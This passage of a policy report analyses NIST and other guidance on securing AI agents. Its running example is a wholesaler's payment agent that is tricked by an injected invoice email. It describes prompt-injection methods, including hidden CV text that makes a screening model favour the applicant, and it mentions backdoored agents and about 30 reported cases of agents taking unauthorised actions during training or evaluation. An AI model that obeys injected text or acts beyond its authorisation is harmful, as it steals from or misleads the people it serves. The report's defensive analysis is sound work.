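The quickest way to connect the agent to the bank is to give it the finance manager's username and password. The bank's records would then show that she made every payment, including the one to the thief. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two NIST identity specialists, describes this kind of credential sharing as common. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

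They also criticise fixed API keys, which are codes that let a program call a service. Anyone who obtains a key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token that expires quickly and covers only a few actions at one service is much less useful to a thief. Standards for such tokens already exist. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a user authorise a program to do particular things without handing over a password, and SPIFFE gives running programs a cryptographic identity.

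NIST argues that security staff have dealt with these problems for decades, and that agents make them worse without changing their nature. The argument is convincing for identity. The wholesaler can follow the advice today, with about as much work as for any other program that handles money.

The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The project would cover identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate work to them, logging their actions, and tracking the data they receive, and it would produce a practice guide. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, the NCCoE is considering the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to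 find and use outside tools, which relies on OAuth for authorisation.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It now reviews comments continuously, with no deadline.

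Booth, Fisher and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise. The centre may take up agents from untrusted outside sources later. The wholesaler's agent is therefore in scope, but a supplier's agent that writes to it about unpaid bills is not. Chatbots that only look up documents and answer questions are also out of scope.

Giving the agent a proper identity would help the wholesaler a good deal after the theft but very little during it. The agent presents its own valid token, so the bank correctly identifies it as the wholesaler's payment agent and sends the money.

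Of the five subjects in the concept paper, data tracking bears most directly on injected instructions. If the system records that a payment request originated in an email from an unknown sender, a policy can treat it differently from a request by the finance manager. This extends identification from the agent to the source of the text it acts on.

### Least privilege when the work varies

NIST's tailored version of AC-06 already includes AI agents among the identities that should have only the access they need. An ordinary payment program follows fixed steps, so an administrator can work out what access it needs. The wholesaler's agent mostly needs to read the inbox and purchase orders and make payments. But it may also need the contract files when an invoice has no order number, or the warehouse records when a delivery is disputed.

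Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They don't answer the question, and in practice the administrator has to guess. If she grants too little access, the agent gets stuck and her coworkers complain, so she will be tempted to grant more than it usually needs.

Giving an agent broad access is riskier than giving a clerk the same access. NIST warns in the blog post that agents may try many routes to a goal, much faster than a person could, and may use tools or data in unexpected ways. Even an agent with strict limits may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The wholesaler should clean up its old accounts before it switches the agent on.

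The administrator can also grant access for each task instead of once for all tasks. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows detailed permissions, so a token could authorize one payment to one supplier up to a stated amount. Something other than the model has to decide when to issue the token, because an agent that can get one just by requesting it will also request one when deceived.

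An agent with permission to read prices, delivery dates and supplier contracts could also combine them into a document more sensitive than any of its sources, then send it to someone entitled to see only one of them. Access rules for individual files do not cover the combined document. Booth and colleagues also list this as an open question.

When several agents work together, each may pass on too much authority when it delegates work. The mail-reading agent might forward a stranger's request, and the payment agent might accept it because it came from another agent with a valid identity. According to NIST's blog post, a specification called Transaction Tokens is being developed to pass authorisation details from agent to agent, so that rights shrink with each delegation. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers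 of the most capable models, still finds significant gaps in guidance on how to grant agents access to tools and how several agents should interact securely.

Least privilege can't prevent all misuse, even with better tokens, because an agent needs some permissions that an attacker would want to exploit. A payment agent, for example, must be able to make payments. Its permissions can restrict the amount and payee, so one reader overstated the problem in a comment under NIST's post by objecting that permissions control an agent's reach but not what it does with them. The objection does apply to any action the permissions still allow.

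### Logging and approval

Under AU-02, the wholesaler might choose to log only logins, payments and changes to settings. After the theft, this log would show that the agent paid an unfamiliar account at 10:42, but not why. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the text the model received, its output and the calls it made to the bank's software. A log without these would be hard to defend under part (d) of the control.

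Recording the agent's reasons is harder. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions "and intent". Even if a signature proves that nobody has altered a log entry, the reason the model gives may not be what caused the action, and after an injection that reason may reflect the attacker's text. The bank's record of the payment is better evidence of what happened, because the agent did not write it.

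Someone also has to read the logs, and methods for doing this well may not exist yet. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as being at an early stage. The wholesaler can keep complete logs and still lack a good way to find the one bad payment among 400.

Much of this logging is for accountability. Security staff use "non-repudiation" to mean evidence strong enough that a person can't later deny having authorised an action. If an agent has its own identity, linked to the manager who delegated the work, the company has a record that the agent paid on her authority. The company's management still has to decide whether she should answer for a payment she never saw.

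NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, and compares this with attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired user accepts one. If a person had to approve every payment to guard against injected instructions, an AI agent handling 400 invoices a month would send that person about 20 requests every working day, nearly all of them harmless. A reflexive approval is in one respect worse than none, because the record will show that a human checked the payment.

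The wholesaler could require a manager's approval only when the payee is new, the amount is unusual or the invoice doesn't match an order. With only a few requests a week, the manager might check each one carefully. The approval screen should also show the original invoice and the account details held by the bank, because a thief who deceived the agent could also deceive a manager who sees only the agent's summary.

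### The dispute over parsing inputs

SI-10 and PW.5.1 call for input validation but give no method for recognising a malicious prompt. NIST comes closer in SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, where it suggests that the software that takes in data should parse it to make sure that nobody is submitting system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified".

Programs send instructions to databases in a language called SQL. If a badly written web form pastes a visitor's text directly into an instruction, a visitor can type SQL in the name field and make the database run it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the instruction and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

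The best-known objection to this analogy comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous. He argues that a database handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. The model has no equivalent of the boundary that a parameterised query enforces, so he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection.

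He doesn't prove that a fix is impossible, and his wording allows for one. Researchers are training models to prioritize their operator's instructions, marking outside text as data, and building detectors. He accepts that marking makes attacks harder. But these methods teach a model to behave as if there were a boundary without creating one, and the model may not behave that way when a text is unlike those in its training.

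NIST wrote the SI-03(08) entry for predictive AI. Its advice to check input for commands is defensible for a conventional predictive system, because the software around the model may well pass that input to a database or a command line.

The problem appears in NIST's workflow for screening job applications, which is almost the same example that David C uses. If the employer built its screening tool on a language model, an applicant could hide text in a CV that the model treats as an instruction to recommend them. A parser looking for system commands would not detect the text, because it is ordinary prose. The employer would be following the overlay and would still be open to the attack. NIST could fix this by stating that the comparison with SQL does not apply to systems in which a language model reads the input, and it should not repeat the comparison in the volumes on generative AI and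 agents.

Another reason parsing fails for the payment agent is that a supplier that has really changed banks will write much the same email as a thief impersonating it. Even if the model could perfectly separate its operator's instructions from the email's contents, that would not show whether the email is genuine. Human clerks face the same problem, so companies have long had somebody call the supplier on a number already on file before using new bank details. They need the same check when an agent reads the mail.

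### Filtering compared with limits

A filter that blocks most attacks can still be useful, but how useful depends on how often the attacker can try. If the filter misses a share *p* of malicious emails and the attacker sends *n*, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for finding a poisoned document in a random sample, except that here more attempts help the attacker instead of the defender.

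| Share of malicious emails the filter misses | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Sending a few hundred emails is easy, so a filter that stops 99% of attacks gives the wholesaler little protection against a persistent attacker. The table's figures apply only if the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the table shows, while one who keeps sending versions of the same text may succeed less often, because a filter that catches the first may catch them all.

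In its request for information, NIST says its technical staff demonstrated the risk of agent hijacking in work described in a January 2025 blog post. The request gives no success rates. To use a rate, the wholesaler would also need to know how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attackers knew about the defence and adapted to it, and what the agent had to do for the attack to count as a success. The backdoored agents in the previous section, for example, had 32 tries at each prompt, and one bad command counted as a success. A vendor that advertises a 99% detection rate against a fixed list of known attacks has not shown how its product would do against a person who keeps changing the text until an attack works.

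David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning rules in ordinary software that give the same result whatever an email says. He treats the language model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special access. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he regards a language model as "inherently confusable", so he wants designers to assume that the trick will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage.

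One rule, which came out of a discussion between two developers, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a supplier may send a wholesaler an invoice but may not operate the wholesaler's bank account. While the wholesaler's AI agent is reading a supplier's email, it should therefore be able to register an invoice and do nothing else. A separate program with no language model can then make the payment if the invoice passes the company's checks.

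| Limit on payments | What an injected instruction could still do |
|---|---|
| Pay only accounts already on the supplier list | Pay a real supplier too early, too much or twice |
| Pay only against an open purchase order, up to its value | Pay for goods that have not arrived |
| Cap the total for each day | Lose up to the cap every day until somebody notices |
| Have a person confirm every new payee by phone | Waste that person's time with false requests |

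Every row still allows some damage, but the wholesaler can work out in advance how much. A daily cap of $5,000 also holds no matter how many times an attacker tries, whereas no filter is guaranteed to block every attempt.

The limits have to be outside the model's control. Telling the agent in its prompt to pay only known suppliers isn't enough, because other text may override that instruction. The agent also can't be able to edit the supplier list, since adding an account to it would bypass the control in the first row of the table.

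Payment limits also don't protect information. If the agent can answer emails, an attacker might get it to reply with another supplier's prices. The wholesaler would have to restrict what the agent can read while it is dealing with a stranger, or whom it can write to. NIST has proposed SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration, and SI-15, on filtering output, for the predictive overlay, and an agent overlay will need them more than that one does.

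The main objection to limits is that they make agents less useful. Paying invoices is a narrow job, and the wholesaler loses little by restricting its agent to known suppliers. A general assistant that browses the web, edits files and writes to anyone is attractive because nobody has to list its tasks beforehand, so each restriction removes some of what the user wanted. The operator of such an agent has to rely more on the model's own resistance to attack. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants to combine deterministic controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", and says that many developers are working on new design patterns, training methods and guardrails. The combination is reasonable, although the Forum's members sell general agents and could be expected to resist a purely restrictive approach. David C also wants both, with most of the effort going into the limits. He suggests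 that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

A filter that misses some attacks can still be useful as an alarm, which the success rates don't reflect. An attacker will probably need several attempts to find a text that works, and the failed ones leave traces. David C recommends looking for failed tool and API calls, which could reveal an attack early. NIST similarly notes under SI-03(08) that a command that can't run where it was submitted may still be a sign that someone is testing the system. If the wholesaler's filter blocks three odd invoices from one sender on Monday, somebody should check that sender's other emails the same day.

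The wholesaler therefore needs other controls to make up for what SI-10 can't do. It can restrict the payees under AC-06, record the emails under AU-02, and require two people to approve a large transfer under AC-03(2). The planned overlay would be much more helpful if NIST explained how to combine these controls instead of treating each one separately.

### When an agent causes an incident

The wholesaler will eventually have to deal with a payment that should not have happened. NIST's guidance on responding to such incidents is SP 800-61, first published in 2004. The third revision became final on 3 April 2025, according to NIST's *Incident Response* page. It is a Community Profile of CSF 2.0 for every organisation's incident response team, as Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop.

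More than 400 people attended the workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST announced two separate lines of work in its slides, *AI Incident Management*. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on harm to national security and public safety.

NIST has kept this division in IR 8621, its report on the workshop. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A of SP 800-61 on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The injected invoice would fall under Part A. If the agent misread a decimal point and paid $12,000 for a $1,200 order, the incident would fall under Part B because there would be no attacker.

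The distinction makes sense for an investigation. After an attack, the wholesaler has to find the sender, check what else they sent and perhaps warn other companies. After a malfunction, it has to find out which other invoices the agent misread. But when the finance manager discovers the missing money, she won't know which kind of incident it is, so the first steps should be the same for both: stop the agent, cancel its access, save the records and call the bank. If NIST publishes two parts, it should put these steps in each, or in front of both.

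A response team traditionally disconnects the infected computer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the workshop's finding that isolating one machine may not be enough to stop an agent, because an agent can act through many connected services. The wholesaler's agent may run on a vendor's servers, in which case unplugging a computer in the accounts office would not stop it. The company has to revoke the agent's credentials, which is easier if it has followed the earlier advice on identity. The bank can quickly cancel a token that belongs only to the agent, but if the agent uses the finance manager's password, the company has to lock her out of the bank too, just when she most needs access.

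Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A daily cap and an automatic stop after, say, three payments to new accounts in an hour both help, since they work when nobody is available to step in. SI-17, on fail-safe procedures, would suit this purpose and is on NIST's list for the predictive overlay.

Afterwards, the investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. An engineer can usually rerun an ordinary program with the same input and see it do the same thing, but an agent may read the same email again and behave correctly. The team therefore depends on records made at the time. Participants wanted better records, including of what happens between a model's input and its action, which conventional monitoring tools may not capture. NIST plans to examine whether SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, needs updating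 for AI. Participants said that prompts, outputs and records of tool use are useful evidence but may contain sensitive information, such as the bank details of the wholesaler's suppliers.

NIST has separate work on highly capable agents that act outside their assigned task during training or testing. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to such incidents, ExecutiveGov reported. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by four leading developers between July and October, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation.

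The planned changes to SP 800-61 have no deadlines, but a company that uses agents can still use its next contract to require the vendor to report incidents, which is one of the workshop's recommendations. If the wholesaler's vendor discovers that its agents are following injected instructions at another customer, the wholesaler would want to know before it processes its next batch of invoices.

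## Who has to follow the guidance, and what it has changed

Federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to most of their computer systems, and so must many companies that handle federal data. Each of the three AI documents becomes binding only if an agency adopts it as policy or a customer writes it into a contract.

### From statute to control catalogue

Agencies' duty to use SP 800-53 comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which Congress first passed in 2002 under a slightly different name and updated in 2014. The act called for two standards (NIST, 2006). Agencies use the first, FIPS 199, to set a system's impact level. The second, *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200), sets requirements in 17 areas, which agencies must meet with controls from SP 800-53.

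Agencies can't get a waiver because FISMA does not provide for any, as NIST notes in the same standard. They have up to a year to comply with changes to the catalogue. The August 2025 release did not change the baselines, so its three new entries became compulsory only for agencies that selected them. Separate rules apply to national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, requires agencies to categorise their systems, select and assess controls, formally authorise each system and keep monitoring it. These requirements, set out in OMB's Circular A-130, also cover federal information on contractors' systems.

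Suppose a firm of 20 people sells a benefits agency a tool that summarises claimants' letters with a language model the firm rents from an AI developer. The agency has to protect the letters with SP 800-53 controls even if they are stored on the firm's servers, so its contract will require the firm to apply many of those controls.

The overlays would have a weaker status. OMB defines an overlay as something an agency uses while tailoring its baseline, and the overlay can be more or less strict than that baseline. Once NIST's generative AI overlay exists, the benefits agency could therefore ignore it and still comply with FISMA, as long as the controls it chose were adequate for the risk. An overlay becomes mandatory if the agency's head adopts it, OMB orders agencies to use it, or a contract includes it.

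FISMA does not apply to a developer that trains a model for private customers, so the developer can ignore SP 800-53 and all three AI documents unless a customer requires them.

### Cloud services

If the firm runs its tool in the cloud, the agency will usually want a service that FedRAMP has authorised. Under FedRAMP's established route, Rev5, a provider implements a baseline of controls from the fifth revision of SP 800-53 and has an assessor check them.

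FedRAMP is replacing this route with one called 20x. It will not accept new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028. Providers that already have a Rev5 certification must adopt a new set of rules by 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

Under 20x, providers work from indicators that describe results, and SP 800-53 becomes a supporting reference. For example, one indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for providers to keep reviewing how effective their security training is, and lists the related SP 800-53 controls.

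The change could make the AI overlays harder to use. NIST is writing them as additions to the moderate baseline, but a provider on the new route may never have worked through that baseline control by control. Someone would first have to match the overlays' entries to FedRAMP's indicators. AI companies may face this problem early, because they were among the few providers that FedRAMP (2026) let into its second 20x pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026.

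### The supplier attestation rule

For a few years, OMB also required software suppliers to attest, on a form, that they followed the government's secure development practices. In March 2022, it told agencies to begin adopting the SSDF immediately (OMB, 2022). That September, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), issued as memorandum M-22-18, turned this into a rule. Agencies could use software only from producers "who can attest to complying" with those practices (quoted in Mayer Brown, *OMB Announces Requirements for Ensuring the Integrity of Software*, 2022).

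OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), which rescinded M-22-18 and its companion, M-23-16. Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of genuine investment in security and neglected insecure hardware.

Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that match their own risks. They may keep using the attestation form, and they may require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials on request. Vought lists the SSDF "and associated appendices" as a source of further information. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the earlier material as discretionary resources that no longer bind agencies in general.

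The rule in M-22-18 never covered NIST's additions for AI, because SP 800-218A came out almost two years later. But OMB could have added some of the AI tasks to the form, making them compulsory for every AI company that sold software to the government. M-26-05 ruled that out for now. SP 800-218A remains in place even though Executive Order 14110, which called for it, has been revoked.

A 20-person firm may not save much work now that a federal form is no longer required by default. One agency may still ask for the form, another may want a bill of materials and a third may send its own questionnaire, whereas a common form at least lets a small supplier answer once.

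### What Congress requires of the Pentagon

The U.S. Congress has moved towards making AI security compulsory in defence contracts. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025 and directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover model weights, source code, training data and the methods behind a model, and draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible.

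Section 1513 comes close to the fixed levels that RAND proposed. The framework must prioritise the most capable systems, which attackers are most likely to want, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must then change the defence procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to comply.

Congress has required the Secretary to write the framework, but contractors will have these duties only once the department puts it into procurement rules or contracts. The section requires a status report within 180 days, in mid-June 2026, but sets no deadline for the framework itself. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the requirements could be mild.

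Congress wants the framework to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* describes CMMC as a unified assessment model for defence contractors that handle certain regulated data. On 13 July, the Pentagon announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) that it was suspending CMMC's second phase, due in November, and reviewing the whole programme. Contractors still have to assess themselves, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that the underlying duties, including SP 800-171, remain enforceable. The AI framework may therefore have to build on a certification scheme that is under review.

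Two other sections of the act apply to the department itself. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary 180 days to write a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address prompt injection, model extraction, unsafe model files and other AI-specific threats, and provide for adopting "industry-recognized frameworks", which Congress does not name. Section 1533 calls for an assessment framework for AI models by June 2027, which must include security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

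### A civilian contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has moved faster. It circulated a draft contract clause on large language models in March 2026, and the final version took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies when the language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into or comes out of the model. The clause would cover the letter-summarising tool if the agency bought it through GSA, but not a chatbot that a supplier uses only for its own office work.

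The clause cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to define which subcontractors the duties pass to. Some of those duties require contractors to do, by set deadlines, things that NIST treats as good practice. The examples in the table come from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

| Duty under the GSA clause | Nearest NIST guidance |
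|---|---|
| Give 30 days' notice before a material change, such as replacing the model | The draft SSDF's practice on updates (PS.4), which has no notes on AI |
| Provide a summary of the steps the system records when it retrieves documents or acts as an agent | AU-02, which lets the organisation choose the events |
| Report a security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours, then daily until it is over | A workshop recommendation to put incident reporting in contracts |
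| Delete fine-tuned weights when the contract ends, unless told otherwise | PS.3.2 in SP 800-218A, on tracking models trained on sensitive data |

The clause also generally restricts government data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services. This brings SP 800-53 into the contract indirectly, through FedRAMP's requirements.

### State law and a Senate bill

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they incorporate national standards and secure unreleased model weights. A developer could cite SP 800-218A in its framework, but the act lets the developer choose the standards and explain its approach.

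In the US Senate, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in September 2026 that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies with defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million that have also either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The suppliers would recertify their reports at least every 90 days. The bill is only a proposal, and as described it would require reports on security measures without setting a minimum standard for them.

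### The prediction about reasonable care

The Cyber AI Profile might be cited in court even against a company that sells nothing to the government. Someone who sues a company for negligence after a breach generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and can use published guidance as evidence of what a careful company does. In its briefing on Mondaq, Crowell & Moring advises companies to see the draft profile as an early sign of how regulators, auditors, plaintiffs and business partners may judge their AI security.

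The argument is plausible, but the briefing cites no judgment or enforcement action that has used the profile this way. Law firms also earn money from advising worried companies. Another legal briefing, the National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), recommends comparing current practices with the draft now but makes no prediction about liability.

The profile would also be hard to use as a legal benchmark because it lets organisations set their own priorities. A defendant could reply that it had considered an outcome and reasonably postponed it. A plaintiff would have a stronger case by pointing to one specific omission, such as a hospital's failure to ask where its vendor's training data came from.

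The risk is more immediate for a company that has promised the government specific security measures. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor can be liable for claiming federal money while knowingly misrepresenting its compliance. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without committing the time and resources to understand and meet them. For the 20-person firm, the security terms in its contracts matter much more than a voluntary profile it has never mentioned to a customer.

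### Whether the guidance changes conduct

The settlements are also evidence that some companies accept security requirements and don't carry them out, even when breaking the promise is expensive. We can't tell from settlements how common this is, since they include only the cases that investigators found and pursued. But they are a good reason not to rely only on a supplier's claim that it follows a voluntary document.

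Companies also adopt strong measures that nobody required. Anthropic introduced its limits on outgoing data under its own policy, which shows that a developer may act voluntarily, but not that NIST's guidance was the reason. If a company's security policy cited SP 800-218A, that would not show that the guidance had changed the company's practices either, because the policy might have listed practices the company already had.

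Vought's memorandum calls the attestation rule "unproven" and "burdensome" but gives no figures on what the process cost or how many flaws or breaches it prevented. A fair test would compare the products of suppliers that attested with those of suppliers that didn't. That was hard while the rule applied to federal suppliers in general. M-26-05 may make it easier, since some agencies will presumably keep the form while others drop it.

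Counting recorded breaches could also mislead researchers. An organisation that starts logging properly will notice intrusions it used to miss, so its count may rise while its security improves. The time it takes to detect an intrusion staged by testers would be a better measure, because the testers know when it began.

Official reviews could provide some of this evidence. Section 1512 required the Secretary of Defense to assess how well the department's AI security practices work and to report the gaps to Congress by 31 August 2026, but not to publish the findings. The plan under section 1513 must include measures of effectiveness. FedRAMP used its second 20x pilot to examine how effective and burdensome its indicators are. The pilot had 14 qualifying submissions, all from providers that had chosen to apply, so it can't show how a typical provider would fare.

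None of these reviews isolates the effect of NIST's AI documents. The overlays are unlikely to have changed much, because NIST has tailored only 11 controls and published them as samples. SP 800-218A has been final for more than two years, long enough to have had an effect. An agency could look for that effect by asking its AI suppliers which of the 48 tasks they carried out before July 2024 and which they have added since, then having an assessor check a sample of the answers.

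### The case for and against voluntary guidance

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that many kinds of organisation can use it without all having to take the same measures. A 20-person firm can follow the advice on safe model files and skip the tasks for companies that train models from scratch. A company can also try out a draft without breaking a rule if the final version differs. The Trump administration has favoured a voluntary approach to AI development in general. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* describes Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, as explicitly rejecting the idea that security requires a licensing regime.

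Supporters also expect voluntary guidance to be quicker, but the record is mixed. GSA took about seven months to go from a first draft to a clause in force, while the Cyber AI Profile is still a preliminary draft almost two years after its concept paper. The comparison is a little unfair, because GSA was writing terms for one kind of purchase and NIST is writing for everybody. GSA's March draft also banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities, and GSA dropped the ban after heavy criticism from industry. Such a mistake in a voluntary document would have done much less harm, since companies could have ignored it.

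The argument against voluntary guidance is that nobody has to do even the minimum. A careful developer pays for protection that its competitors can skip, and customers may not be able to see the difference. Compulsory rules solve this only if somebody checks compliance, which is expensive. Troutman Pepper Locke cites a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification under CMMC can cost a small firm about $593,800. That figure is for SP 800-171, not the AI documents, but it shows why a rule that is sensible for a large AI developer could drive a 20-person supplier out of the market.

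Self-assessment is cheaper than outside assessment but gives the buyer less assurance. Agencies could reserve outside assessments for suppliers whose failure would do the most damage and accept a short self-assessment from the rest. Section 1513 allows for something like this, because it calls for requirements proportionate to the risk and fitted to what each contractor does.

Small firms can also be burdened when their suppliers have no duties. According to Legal 500, a contractor under the GSA clause may be responsible for meeting its requirements even when it doesn't control the underlying model. If the rented model changes or someone breaks into the developer's systems, the 20-person firm has to notify the government on time, using information that the developer holds. The firm must therefore negotiate reporting terms with a much larger company that may have little reason to agree. Modest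 minimum requirements for the largest developers, including a duty to tell their business customers about incidents and model changes, would make the small firm's obligations easier to meet.
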